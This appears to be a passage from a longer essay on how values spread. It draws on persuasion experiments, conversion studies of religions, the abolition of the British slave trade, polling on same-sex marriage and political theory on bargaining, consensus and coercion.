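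The researchers then obtained receipts for 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students had made on campus with their identity cards. They concentrated on purchases of at least $4.99 to leave out most snacks and drinks. In the meat group, the share of these purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent. In the charity group, it stayed at 52 per cent. The difference lasted for at least several weeks and showed no sign of fading. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, so the fall came from many students buying somewhat less meat.

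As a second measure, the researchers gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. In both groups, 10 per cent of those who used it bought a meal without meat. But only a third of students used their vouchers, which left too few purchases to rule out an effect almost as large as the one in the receipts. The researchers also couldn't fully randomise who went to which class, so the two groups may have differed in ways nobody measured.

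Still, other experiments have had similar results. A separate team, Jalil and colleagues, found in 2020 that students bought less meat after learning about the ethics of eating it. In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) gave Rachels's article to 730 more students, who then discussed it in small groups. They again reported that the students ate less meat.

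It is less clear that Rachels's argument caused the change in the students. Every teaching assistant who led a discussion about meat was a vegetarian, and some told their students so. After reading the same article, 59 per cent of one assistant's students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, but only 27 per cent of another's did, about the same as in the charity group. Students may have changed because they liked their teacher, or because meeting a vegetarian made being one seem less odd.

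The students' opinions also barely predicted what they bought. The correlation between condemning factory-farmed meat and the share of purchases containing meat was −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation. Some students may have bought less meat because ham had started to seem unappetising, without changing their moral views.

The charity classes may even have backfired. Students who had just read Singer's argument against luxuries were less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending a lot on them. Perhaps they resented the challenge or realised how much they would have to give up.

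A likeable teacher who lives by what she teaches would help spread a mistaken value as well as a correct one, and so would a film chosen for its emotional force. Rachels's factual premise is different, because students can look up how farms treat pigs. The experiment can't show how much that matters, since nobody taught the opposite view with equal skill. The researchers chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about it think it would be better to eat less from factory farms. The results therefore show that a class can move students towards the experts' view, but not whether one could also move them away from it.

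### Ten minutes on the doorstep

Philosophy students choose to hear arguments, but *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) examined whether a stranger at the door can change people's minds. It studied canvassers in Miami who wanted to reduce prejudice against transgender people. *Science* had recently retracted a paper about canvassing by one of the same organisations, so a sound study was badly needed.

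Broockman and Kalla recruited voters for what looked like an unrelated series of opinion surveys, then randomly assigned them to a conversation about either transgender people or recycling. When canvassers visited, 501 of the voters came to the door. In the conversations about transgender people, which lasted about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters what they thought of a local law against discrimination and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They also asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to connect that experience to what transgender people go through.

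The conversations warmed voters' feelings towards transgender people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, more than the 8.5 points by which Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed between 1998 and 2012. The effect lasted at least three months and did not depend on whether the canvasser was transgender.

Support for the law didn't differ between the groups in the first two surveys. The researchers suspected that many voters in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition to the question. With the definition, support was 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale among voters who had talked about transgender people. The researchers had registered their explanation before running the new survey, which makes it more credible than one devised afterwards. An advertisement attacking such laws lowered support in both groups, but the gap remained.

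Canvassers in the earlier study combined information, arguments, stories and sympathetic listening, so it couldn't show which of these worked. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, separated them in an experiment on attitudes to immigrants living in the United States without authorisation. Canvassers in Tennessee and California reached 2,374 voters before the 2018 elections. With some voters, they corrected common misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies. With others, they also told stories about immigrants they knew, asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion, and listened without judging the answers. A third group had a brief chat about something unrelated.

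Argument alone had no detectable effect. The version with stories and listening reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. The effect lasted at least four months. The share of welcoming policies that people strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 per cent.

These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to win people over by reasoning, but the experiment tested argument under difficult conditions. The conversations without stories lasted five minutes on average and were with a stranger the voter hadn't invited, whereas Alexander recommends patient discussion between willing partners. The longer conversations, which included stories, contained all the same arguments, and the stories may have made people more willing to listen to them.

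Two further experiments were also about prejudice against transgender people. In one, canvassers had the same effect, 0.08 standard deviations, whether they exchanged stories with voters or only showed and discussed a video of a transgender woman telling hers. In the other, exchanging stories by phone had about half the effect. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, later separated three ways of using stories and found support for perspective-getting, their term for hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group.

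Kalla and Broockman suggest that stories work because people don't like to admit they were wrong and resist when they feel someone is trying to change their minds. A story feels less like an attempt to persuade and is harder to argue with, and people absorbed in it are less critical. This should worry an advocate who wants to give people reasons they can examine and reject.

Telling a story can also be an honest way to persuade. A voter who remembers how much a stranger's kindness once meant to him may notice that he values compassion but hasn't been showing any to immigrants. He has found an inconsistency in his own views, and he can still decide that the two cases are different. Someone who has never met an immigrant learns something true by hearing what one has been through.

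But an opponent of immigration could use the same method, asking voters about a time when someone broke the rules and got ahead of them, listening just as kindly, and letting them draw their own conclusions. Kalla and Broockman say that their theory is neutral about what the stories contain, and that the effects might cancel out if both sides used the method, though they hope people might still become more tolerant of their opponents. An earlier experiment with canvassing about abortion failed to persuade people, but there is no sign that the method fails more often when it is used to promote mistaken views.

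### When people have already picked a side

Even these small effects are unusual. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments on whether mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising change which candidate Americans vote for. The average effect in general elections was zero. They then ran nine door-to-door canvassing experiments of their own, and the average was zero again. Opposing campaigns weren't simply cancelling each other out, because a rival couldn't have known which voters had been contacted and so couldn't have aimed its replies only at them.

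Campaigns did change minds in primaries and in votes on single issues, where the ballot doesn't show which option belongs to the voter's party. Kalla and Broockman think that by the end of a general election, voters have heard everything they care to remember and mostly follow the party label. If so, an advocate should hope that her cause doesn't become identified with a party, because people can then decide what to think of it without considering the arguments.

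In general elections, campaigns could also change minds by contacting voters many months early, but the effect disappeared before election day. That would not help an advocate who wants lasting change, whether she is right or wrong. Campaigns had more success when the opposing candidate held an unusually unpopular position and they worked hard to find voters who would object to it. This method works better for people telling the truth, because journalists can check the candidate's position. But it doesn't show that the position is mistaken, and it would have worked well against a candidate who opposed slavery in a society that approved of it.

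### Waiting for the next generation

A society's values can change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with different values take their place. Sociologists call this generational replacement. In 2020 the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey compared it with the idea that people keep updating their views throughout their lives. They examined 183 attitudes and behaviours using an American survey in which the same people answered the same questions three times over four years. Most of the changes they found were short-lived or looked like measurement errors. Overall, the answers fitted better with the idea that people settle into their views early and keep them. Lasting change did happen, somewhat more often among younger people and on issues getting a lot of public attention.

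If most adults keep their values, a society's values will change slowly. Suppose people spend 60 years as adults, so about one adult in 60 is replaced each year. Suppose also that 30 per cent of today's adults think factory farming is wrong, that 60 per cent of each new generation will, and that nobody changes their mind after growing up. The share of adults who think it is wrong then rises by half a percentage point a year and takes 40 years to reach 50 per cent.

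The conversion rates in the earlier equation were based on the assumption that anyone might be persuaded at any age. If Kiley and Vaisey are right, an advocate should expect much lower rates among older people and direct more of her arguments at the young. The students at Riverside may have been unusually easy to persuade because they were young, and a similar class for 60-year-olds might achieve much less.

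Generational replacement doesn't favour correct values by itself. People with mistaken views die no sooner than people with correct ones, so the effect depends on what young people come to believe. Some will hear good arguments before their views have settled, but many others will pick up their values from parents, schools and friends, who can pass on moral errors as easily as moral truths.

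## How religions and moral movements spread by conversion

Adults also pick up values from the people close to them. In 1962 and 1963 the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark observed a tiny religious group on the American West Coast whose members expected God to restore the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) disguised the group's name, but Breschel, in an encyclopedia entry on Lofland, identifies it as the early Unification Church, whose followers were later called Moonies. A Korean missionary had brought the faith to America in 1959. She won five committed converts in her first two years, and by the end of 1964 the group had more than 150 members.

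Lofland and Stark thought a convert had to meet seven conditions. He had felt some strain for a long time, tended to look for religious answers, and saw himself as a seeker. He came across the group at a turning point, such as a failed exam or a move to a new town, and grew fond of at least one member. He had no friends or relatives outside the group close enough to hold him back. To become a full-time worker for the cause, he also needed daily contact with existing full-time workers.

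Belief usually followed friendship. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". One newly married student was close to joining, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he tearfully told the group he was leaving, though he still thought its message was probably true. Months later he stopped believing it. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of a later book by Stark, converts tend to credit the beauty of the teachings for their conversion, but Stark had known them when they still found the teachings odd.

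Lofland studied one small group, and he later said he had never meant the model for wider use. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) compared ten case studies of different groups and singled out only two of the seven conditions: bonds with members and intensive contact with them. Mormon figures that Alexander quotes also suggest that friendship matters. About one in a thousand knocks on a stranger's door leads to a conversion, compared with half of first meetings in the home of a Mormon friend or relative. But someone who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house is probably curious already, so the friendship can't explain the whole difference.

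Friendship can win converts to any doctrine. Lofland and Stark thought the group they studied had few if any advantages over other unusual religions except that its members were there to make their pitch. It recruited mainly by sending members to other groups' religious meetings, where they pretended to be seekers.

A movement that grows through friendship needs members who have friends outside it. Suppose 1,000 members each have five close friends who don't belong, and one in a hundred of these friends joins each year. The movement gains 50 people a year. If members spend so much time together that each has only one close friend outside, it gains ten. The intense contact that makes members more committed can therefore slow the movement's growth.

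### Forty per cent a decade

Stark later used what he had learned about modern converts to explain the rise of Christianity. He supposed that there were 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and that their number grew by 40 per cent every decade, or about 3.4 per cent a year. By 300 there would have been about 6.3 million, roughly a tenth of the Roman Empire's population. Mormons grew at about the same rate between 1880 and 1980, so Stark thought the rise of Christianity required neither miracles nor the mass conversions that many historians had assumed.

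| Year | Christians | Share of 60 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.002% |
| 100 | 7,500 | 0.01% |
| 200 | 218,000 | 0.4% |
| 250 | 1.2 million | 2% |
| 300 | 6.3 million | 10.5% |

At this rate, the movement adds 400 people in its first decade and 1.8 million in its last. An observer in 300 might have thought something extraordinary had just happened, even if each Christian was, on average, converting neighbours no faster than before.

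Stark guessed the starting number of Christians. In *Conversion and Christian Growth*, the first chapter of *The Rise of Christianity*, he explains why he didn't use the 5,000 believers that the Book of Acts reports in Jerusalem, a city of perhaps 20,000 people. Religious movements are easy to overcount. In 1984, a Toronto magazine claimed that the city had 10,000 Hare Krishna members, but researchers who checked found 80.

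The historian Bart Ehrman, in *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, thinks a starting figure of 1,000 Christians is still too high. He starts with about 20 followers who came to believe in the resurrection soon after Jesus died. To reach six million by 312, the group would have had to grow by 56 per cent a decade. With 40 followers, the rate is 53 per cent. Doubling the starting number makes little difference to the required rate because growth compounds over such a long time.

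The smooth curve is a more serious problem. Hopkins (1998), in *Christian Number and its Implications*, adopted it for the sake of argument but compared it to goalposts, which are arbitrarily placed but useful for measuring the game. The six million at the end is also a guess, so the 40 per cent is just the rate that connects two guesses. Hopkins adds that early writers probably counted as Christians many people who wouldn't have called themselves that, such as occasional visitors and people who still sacrificed to the old gods.

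Egypt provides some independent evidence, because its dry climate preserved thousands of documents containing personal names. *How Christian was Fourth Century Egypt?* (Depauw and Clarysse, 2013) uses the share of Christian names to estimate that Christians made up 20 to 30 per cent of the population around 313 and a majority around 350. Roger Bagnall had pioneered the method. His figures, listed in Evangelical Textual Criticism's *Christianization of Egypt* (2009), jump from 2.4 per cent in 274 to 13.5 per cent a year later, and from 18 per cent in 313 to 50 per cent in 318. Egyptians can't have converted that suddenly, so much of the change must be noise from small samples. Names also reflect what parents hoped for their children. *Onomastic Statistics and the Christianization of Egypt* (2014), a reply to Depauw and Clarysse, objects that counting names doesn't establish what being a Christian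 meant.

In *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*, Peter Turchin fitted a logistic curve to Bagnall's figures. The conversion equation used earlier produces the same S-shape. Turchin's curve also closely matched the share of Christians among high Roman officials between 324 and 455. He treats this as a successful prediction, but it is weak evidence that people were converting one another, because emperors appointed those officials and increasingly preferred Christians.

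Some of the growth came from families. The Book of Acts describes people who accepted baptism with their whole households, and nobody knows how many of their wives, children and slaves had a choice. Alexander also calculates that Christians could have grown by 40 per cent a decade without converting anybody if they had raised about three times as many children as pagans did. He doubts that the gap was anywhere near that large, because the pagan population held roughly steady for centuries.

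### What the emperors added

Constantine, the first Christian emperor, converted around 312. He gave the Church money and land, and excused its clergy from costly public duties. In 380 Theodosius told all his subjects to follow the form of Christianity he approved, and in the early 390s he banned pagan sacrifice. In the sixth century Justinian ordered the remaining pagans to accept baptism.

Stark saw Constantine's conversion more as a response to Christianity's growth than as a cause of it, and Ehrman also thinks Christianity might have prevailed without Constantine. Hopkins, by contrast, treats the Church's alliance with the state as the start of a second great phase of growth.

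Patheos' *How Did Christianity Grow from 20 people to 30 million* (2018) gives Ehrman's estimates: 160,000 Christians in the year 200, about three million in 300 and 30 million in 400. In an empire of 60 million, the log-odds of being Christian therefore rose by about 3 in each century. This puts the conversion advantage at about 0.03 a year both before and after the emperors began supporting the Church. The estimates are too rough to show whether imperial support made little difference or made up for the remaining people being harder to convert.

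Christianity also spread through the Persian Empire, but no king adopted it, and Christians remained a minority. Without a friendly emperor, they might have remained a minority in Rome too. But Persia had a strong state religion of its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the emperor's support.

### Islam after the conquests

Arab armies conquered Egypt in 642 and most of Iran by 651, but most people in both countries kept their religions for generations. In 1979, the historian Richard Bulliet estimated how quickly they converted, using medieval Muslim biographical dictionaries. Entries often listed a man's ancestors, and if the names changed from Persian to Muslim, Bulliet could work out roughly when the family had converted.

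Bulliet's curve for Iran is a slow S. Roughly a tenth of the families had converted by 750, two-fifths by the middle of the ninth century, and nearly all by the end of the eleventh. He dated the Muslim majority in Egypt to the ninth century, and according to Dosoo, in *Magical Names*, later scholars broadly agree. The dictionaries mostly cover scholars and well-off townsmen, so villagers may have converted later. Bulliet's percentages are shares of the families who eventually converted, so his curve has to reach 100 per cent even though some Zoroastrians, Christians and Jews never did.

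Muslim rulers seldom forced the people they conquered to convert, and some early governors even discouraged it because non-Muslims paid an extra tax. But conquest changed what people gained by converting. Converts could escape the tax and had better prospects in government. A Muslim man could marry a Christian or Jewish woman and their children would be Muslims, while a Muslim woman could not marry outside the faith. Classical Islamic law also made leaving Islam punishable by death.

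A ban on leaving can make a shrinking view spread without forcing anyone to join. In the earlier example, holders of the false view converted others at a rate of 0.02 a month and lost members at a rate of 0.03, so their view shrank. If a law stops members from leaving, their conversion advantage becomes +0.02, and the false view grows from 10 per cent of the population to 50 per cent in about nine years, although its arguments are no better. Christian emperors used milder measures, such as a law of 381 that barred Christians who had returned to paganism from leaving property by will.

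Islam reached much of Southeast Asia without an invading army. Muslim merchants had traded there for centuries, and by the 1290s a few ports in northern Sumatra had Muslim rulers. The rulers of Melaka, the region's great trading port, converted in the fifteenth century. Conversion brought them closer ties with Muslim merchants. Teachers, many of them Sufi mystics, explained the faith in terms that fitted local ideas. But some rulers, once converted, fought to spread the religion. The king of Gowa, on the island of Sulawesi, became a Muslim in 1605 and went to war with neighbouring kingdoms until they converted too.

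### Chiefs and small islands

To learn what speeds conversion, researchers need to compare many societies that met the same religion at different times. Joseph Watts and colleagues found such societies among the Austronesian peoples, who speak related languages and live from Madagascar to the eastern Pacific. The 70 societies they studied ranged from small egalitarian communities to large, complex ones such as Hawaii, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *How Do Religious Ideologies Spread?* Each society reached the point where half its people were Christian between 1668 and 1950, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2019).

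*Christianity spread faster in small, politically structured societies* (2018) compared two explanations of how Christianity spreads. The first is that it spreads from the top, when missionaries convert a chief and his people follow. The second is that it spreads from the bottom, because it offers dignity and a better afterlife to the poor. The results supported the first explanation. Societies with more political organisation converted faster, while social inequality had no reliable effect.

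Tahiti is an example of conversion from the top. Its king, Pomare II, took up Christianity while rivals were challenging his rule. In 1815 he defeated an army that still fought for the old gods, and the island quickly became Christian. Missionaries had persuaded the king, but his victory gave his subjects other reasons to convert.

Smaller populations also converted faster. Watts told the NZ Herald that large societies can be slow to pick up new ideas, even though people often think of them as sources of innovation. One possible reason, based on the conversion equation, is that a larger society has more people to reach. Even if people in both societies are equally easy to persuade, a view that takes 115 years to spread from one person to half of a population of one million would take only about 58 years to spread to half of a population of 1,000.

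The study can't rule out other explanations, such as missionaries putting more effort into places with powerful chiefs, or colonial governments pushing some societies harder than others. It found no reliable effect of inequality, but the poor may still have found something attractive in Christianity, since the researchers compared whole societies instead of the people within them.

### Ending the British slave trade

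In May 1787 twelve men met at a London printing shop and founded a committee to abolish the slave trade. British ships were then carrying tens of thousands of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic every year, and few people in Britain had questioned the trade. Nine of the twelve were Quakers, who already had a network of friends and correspondents across the country. The committee used this network to distribute pamphlets, raise money and organise local groups.

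The campaign used both asymmetric and symmetric methods, in Alexander's terms. Defenders of the trade claimed that it trained sailors for the navy. Thomas Clarkson, one of the twelve, went through the crew lists of slave ships and found that their sailors died in large numbers. This evidence was asymmetric because anyone could check the lists, and honest lists could not have supported the other side. The potter Josiah Wedgwood made a medallion of a kneeling man in chains, which moved people and became fashionable jewellery. The medallion was symmetric because a clever design could also have won sympathy for the planters.

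In 1792 about 390,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade, and hundreds of thousands gave up sugar grown by slaves. The planters and merchants had more money than the campaigners and strong support in Parliament. The House of Commons voted that year to end the trade gradually, but the Lords stalled, and the French Revolution then made popular campaigns look dangerous. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, by 283 votes to 16 in the Commons.

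The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that abolition succeeded because Caribbean slavery was becoming less useful to British capitalism. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. If Drescher was right, Britain gave up a valuable business largely because so many people had come to think it was wrong. That would make abolition one of the best examples of moral persuasion, although persuasion was not enough on its own.

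Ending slavery itself took another 26 years. In late 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica, and the authorities' savage suppression of the revolt shocked the British public. A reform of Parliament in 1832 weakened the planters, and more than a million people signed petitions the following year. The campaigners had won the moral argument, but they still had to bargain over the terms of abolition. The Act of 1833 freed about 800,000 people, but most had to keep working for their former owners for several years. The owners received £20 million, and the people they had enslaved received nothing.

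Britain also imposed its new values on others. Its naval patrols captured some 1,600 slave ships and freed around 150,000 people over about sixty years. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slavers, and Brazil passed an effective ban on the trade within months. In 1851 the navy bombarded Lagos and replaced its ruler with one who agreed to stop selling slaves. Abolitionists had relied mostly on argument and votes within Britain, but the trade might have lasted decades longer if they had waited to persuade everyone who profited from it.

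### Same-sex marriage in the United States

In 1996, 27 per cent of Americans thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support reached 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023. The log-odds of support rose by about 0.07 a year between 1996 and 2022, more than twice as fast as Ehrman's estimates imply for Christianity in the third and fourth centuries.

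Generational replacement can't explain all of the 44-point rise in support for same-sex marriage. At the earlier replacement rate of one adult in 60 a year, 43 per cent of adults were new by 2022. Support would have risen by only 43 points even if every newcomer had supported same-sex marriage and everyone they replaced had opposed it. Real generations differ much less than that, so a great many adults must have changed their minds, which Kiley and Vaisey found to be uncommon.

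Personal ties probably helped the campaign for same-sex marriage. Gay people are born into families of every religion and party, so when millions of them came out, their opponents often already loved one of them. Lofland and Stark's converts had to make friends in the movement before they took its ideas seriously, but many opponents of same-sex marriage only had to learn that a friend or son was gay, an advantage that campaigns for chickens can't count on.

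The campaign for same-sex marriage relied on the state less than the others did. Gallup found majority support in 2011, four years before the Supreme Court guaranteed same-sex marriage nationwide. But courts in a few states had already allowed it, beginning with Massachusetts in 2004, and having married same-sex couples as neighbors may have reassured people. The law had also hindered the campaign, since voters in about 30 states had put bans in their constitutions.

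Support for same-sex marriage has since fallen six points, to 65 per cent in May 2026. Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) gives the poll's margin of error as four points. If the earlier polls had the same margin, a difference between two polls would have to be about 5.7 points before it was unlikely to be chance, and this fall is only just larger. But support has slipped a little every year since 2023, and among Republicans it has dropped from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent, which is far too much to be chance. Support among Democrats has stayed at 87 per cent.

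Gallup notes that conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes during the same years. That fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that voters tend to follow their party once they associate an issue with it, though a poll can't show what caused the change. No new argument against same-sex marriage seems to have appeared in 2022. If many of the Republicans who began supporting same-sex marriage in the 2010s were following the people around them, they could withdraw their support for the same reason.

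### Ideas that spread and ideas that are correct

Christianity and Islam each have roughly two billion followers or more, but they disagree about whether Jesus was the son of God. At least one of them has therefore spread a false belief to an enormous number of people and sustained it for well over a thousand years. So advocates can't take the growth of their movement as evidence that its values are correct.

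Ideas spread better by conversion when people like to pass them on and find them hard to give up. It helps if believers are told to recruit their friends and not to hold rival beliefs, and if they have reasons to have large families. Keeping children in the movement matters most once there is no one left to convert. If each generation replaces itself, a movement that keeps 95 per cent of its children will be at 77 per cent of its original size after five generations, compared with 33 per cent for one that keeps 80 per cent.

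The Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in the United States in the early nineteenth century, treated men and women as equals in religious leadership, refused to fight in wars and shared their property. They were also celibate, so they had to replace every member who died by converting or adopting someone. After the middle of the century they dwindled from several thousand to almost none, for reasons that had little to do with whether they were right about equality or war.

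Correct values may still have some advantage. Slavery was legal through most of recorded history, and no country now permits it in law, though countries disagree about much else. Abolitionists' arguments held up under scrutiny in many cultures. But colonial rule and the British navy also spread the ban, so its reach is an imperfect measure of how good those arguments were.

Looking only at movements that succeeded also makes conversion seem more powerful than it is. Manichaeism, a religion from third-century Persia, won followers from North Africa to China. Roman, Persian and Chinese rulers all persecuted it, and the Uyghur state in Central Asia was the only powerful one to support it for long. It has almost disappeared. Its missionaries may have been as persuasive as Christian ones, and its failure doesn't show that its beliefs were less true.

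An advocate could copy the methods the most successful movements used to keep their members, such as discouraging friendships with outsiders or making it hard to leave. Her movement would probably grow faster, but its members would also find it harder to tell her if she was wrong. If members can leave freely, she will lose some, but she can ask them why they left.

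## Persuasion compared with bargaining and seizure

An advocate who relies on persuasion gives up a good deal of control. If she wants to end the caging of hens, she could win over the public, pay farmers to change their barns, or take power and ban cages by decree. Four tests help to compare these plans: whether the people affected go along with the result for reasons of their own (acceptance), whether they can undo it if it proves to be a mistake (correction), whether it would outlast the advocate's power (durability), and how much rivals could gain by making threats (exposure).

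A plan for spreading values can make them last by making them hard to correct. A decree may survive for centuries if the ruler jails anyone who questions it, but its survival is good only if the decree was right.

### Arguments and threats in two assemblies

Most political agreements come from a mixture of persuasion and bargaining. The political theorist Jon Elster studied this mixture in two assemblies that wrote constitutions, the Federal Convention in Philadelphia in 1787 and the Constituent Assembly in Paris from 1789 to 1791. In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, Elster (2005) defines arguing as trying to persuade people with rational arguments, which have to be valid, and bargaining as exchanging promises and threats, which only have to be credible.

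The Americans met in secret. James Madison later explained that delegates who had taken a public position would have felt bound to defend it, whereas in private they could change their minds. Elster, in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, finds exceptionally fine discussion in Madison's notes, but also exceptionally hard bargaining, because delegates behind closed doors had less need to sound public-spirited. Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the union, the small ones would find a foreign ally. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania answered that the country had to unite, and "if persuasion does not unite it, the sword will." Both sides later rephrased their threats about what they would do as warnings about what would happen.

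The French debated in public and always appealed to the public interest. But the radicals insisted on roll-call votes, which let people circulate lists of their opponents' names in Paris, and many delegates spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear. Elster thinks this fear did much to defeat proposals for an upper house and an absolute royal veto, although from the speeches alone it would look as if better arguments had defeated them.

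States that threatened to leave the union over slavery also got their way at the Philadelphia convention. The constitution let them keep importing enslaved people until 1808 and barred any earlier amendment of that clause. Nearly 700,000 people were enslaved in 1790, and none of them had a delegate at the convention. A bargain serves those who have something to offer or withhold, so the parties can ignore enslaved people, animals and future generations.

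Arguing gives outsiders slightly better prospects, even when the speakers are insincere. A large party that wants majority voting will talk about stable government, and a small party that wants proportional voting will talk about fair representation. Elster calls this pressure to sound impartial "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", a phrase Damele discusses in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*. Selfish speakers who hope to win over people with no stake in the matter may end up with a proposal that serves those people too. Elster points out that the pretence would be useless if nobody ever cared about the public interest.

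Italy's constitution-makers struck a bargain in 1946 and 1947 that was easier to correct than the Americans' had been. According to Damele, the Christian Democrats wanted the constitution to declare marriage indissoluble, and most of the left opposed this. A draft compromise called the family a "natural society", a phrase each side could interpret in its own way, and the final text didn't mention indissolubility. Parliament could therefore legalise divorce in 1970, and voters upheld the law four years later.

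### Agreement that doesn't depend on a balance of power

The philosopher John Rawls explained in *Political Liberalism* (1993) why some agreements collapse when one side grows stronger. He used the term "modus vivendi" for an arrangement that each side keeps only because it can't do better. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe sometimes tolerated each other on this basis. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion, so either might have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough.

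People with different religions and philosophies can support the same political principles for moral reasons of their own, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks faith is worthless unless people choose it, and an atheist might support it because he values independence. Neither has a reason to abandon religious freedom after their side wins an election. Rawls called this "stability for the right reasons", and a consensus of this kind does well on both acceptance and durability.

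Rawls thought that free and reasonable people will always disagree about religion and morality, and that only an oppressive state could keep a whole society committed to one complete moral outlook. If he was right, the campaigner can't hope to convert everybody, but she could still win broad support for ending cages from people who don't share her other views. If a society came to agree with her about everything, she should suspect that someone had been silencing dissent.

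Spain's experience fits Rawls's account. Elster describes how a small majority adopted the constitution of 1931 and imposed its secular, left-wing principles on its opponents. Civil war broke out five years later. In 1978 the parties traded concessions on the Church, the regions and economic policy until they had something close to consensus, and that constitution is still in force. Two cases are weak evidence, however, especially as the negotiators of 1978 also had to worry about Franco's army and Basque terrorists.

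Sometimes an advocate has to give up power to reach an agreement others will accept. After communism fell in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel and his movement, Civil Forum, wrote the rules for the first free election. Havel preferred majority voting, which would also have let Civil Forum sweep the parliament. They chose proportional voting instead, so that every political tendency would have seats, including the Communists. One of Havel's colleagues told Elster that they were "winners that accepted a degree of self-limitation". The concession did not prevent the country from splitting into two states three years later.

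Agreement reached by persuasion may still result from unequal power. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that discussion favours people whom others already take seriously. She cited studies of American juries in which men and jurors with high-status jobs talked more than others. Our farmer might likewise give in because the campaigner has had more practice at debating, or because the supermarket that buys his eggs is on her side.

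The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a justification for someone's power doesn't count if they accept it only because that same power made them. If the campaigner convinces the farmer with a study of broken bones, the farmer can find out who paid for the study and may still be convinced, but if he agrees for fear of losing his contract, he is unlikely to go on agreeing once he has another buyer. Manipulation fails this test for a similar reason, even though it involves no force.

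Unequal power therefore weakens the case for persuasion but doesn't make persuasion equivalent to seizure. An advocate can reduce the inequality, for example by paying for the farmer to consult his own vet, and her arguments may still succeed. Someone who seizes power can't do this, because seizure depends on the other side being too weak to refuse.

### Can force produce belief?

Someone who takes power without consent might still hope that people will agree with her later. John Locke thought force could never achieve this. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), he argued that true religion is a matter of inward conviction, while a ruler has only outward force. A fine can make a man go to church, but it can't make him believe what he hears there.

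Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied in 1690 that force can work "indirectly and at a distance". He argued that most people take their religion from habit and never consider the case against it. Moderate penalties could make them listen to arguments they would otherwise ignore, and the arguments would then persuade them. A mild modern example is the course at Riverside that required students to study the ethics of eating meat, after which they bought less of it.

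The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1988 that Proast's reply defeats Locke's claim that coercion is useless. Belief depends on what people read and hear, and a government can control much of that by banning books and running schools.

Locke's other arguments have held up better. He replied to Proast that a fine for dissenters would punish people who had studied the official religion carefully and rejected it, while sparing conformists who had never thought about it. Officials can't see whether somebody has considered an argument properly, so they will be tempted to treat disagreement as proof that he hasn't.

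In the original *Letter*, Locke had also written that "every church is orthodox to itself". If rulers may use force for the true religion, each will use it for his own. Since they disagree, most will force people into error. This argument holds even if force works, and the danger is greater if it works well.

### Imposed values that lasted

Force does sometimes spread values. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared East and West Germans after reunification, using surveys from 1997 and 2002. East Germans were more likely to want the state to support old, ill or unemployed people. This was partly because they were poorer, but a large difference remained after the economists allowed for income. They estimated that the gap would take 20 to 40 years to close.

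These attitudes outlasted the East German state, though it is less clear that the state created them. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed in 2020 that the two regions differed before 1945, and that almost a fifth of East Germany's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up. People who disliked state control were presumably more likely to leave. Those who stayed may also have come to value state support by living with it, regardless of what they were taught about socialism. East Germans brought down the regime in 1989 despite 40 years of official teaching.

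The Nazi government lasted only 12 years. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare people who had grown up under the regime with older and younger Germans. Extreme anti-Semitic views were two to three times as common among people who had been children under the Nazis as in the population as a whole. The difference remained half a century after the regime fell, even though German schools and politicians had spent decades condemning what it stood for.

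Voigtländer and Voth also found that the indoctrination had the most effect in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914. It is easier for a government to teach people something they are already inclined to believe than to teach them that chickens matter. The effects of the indoctrination outlasted Nazi rule, but even in the generation most affected, extremists were a minority, and Germans born after the war were much less anti-Semitic.

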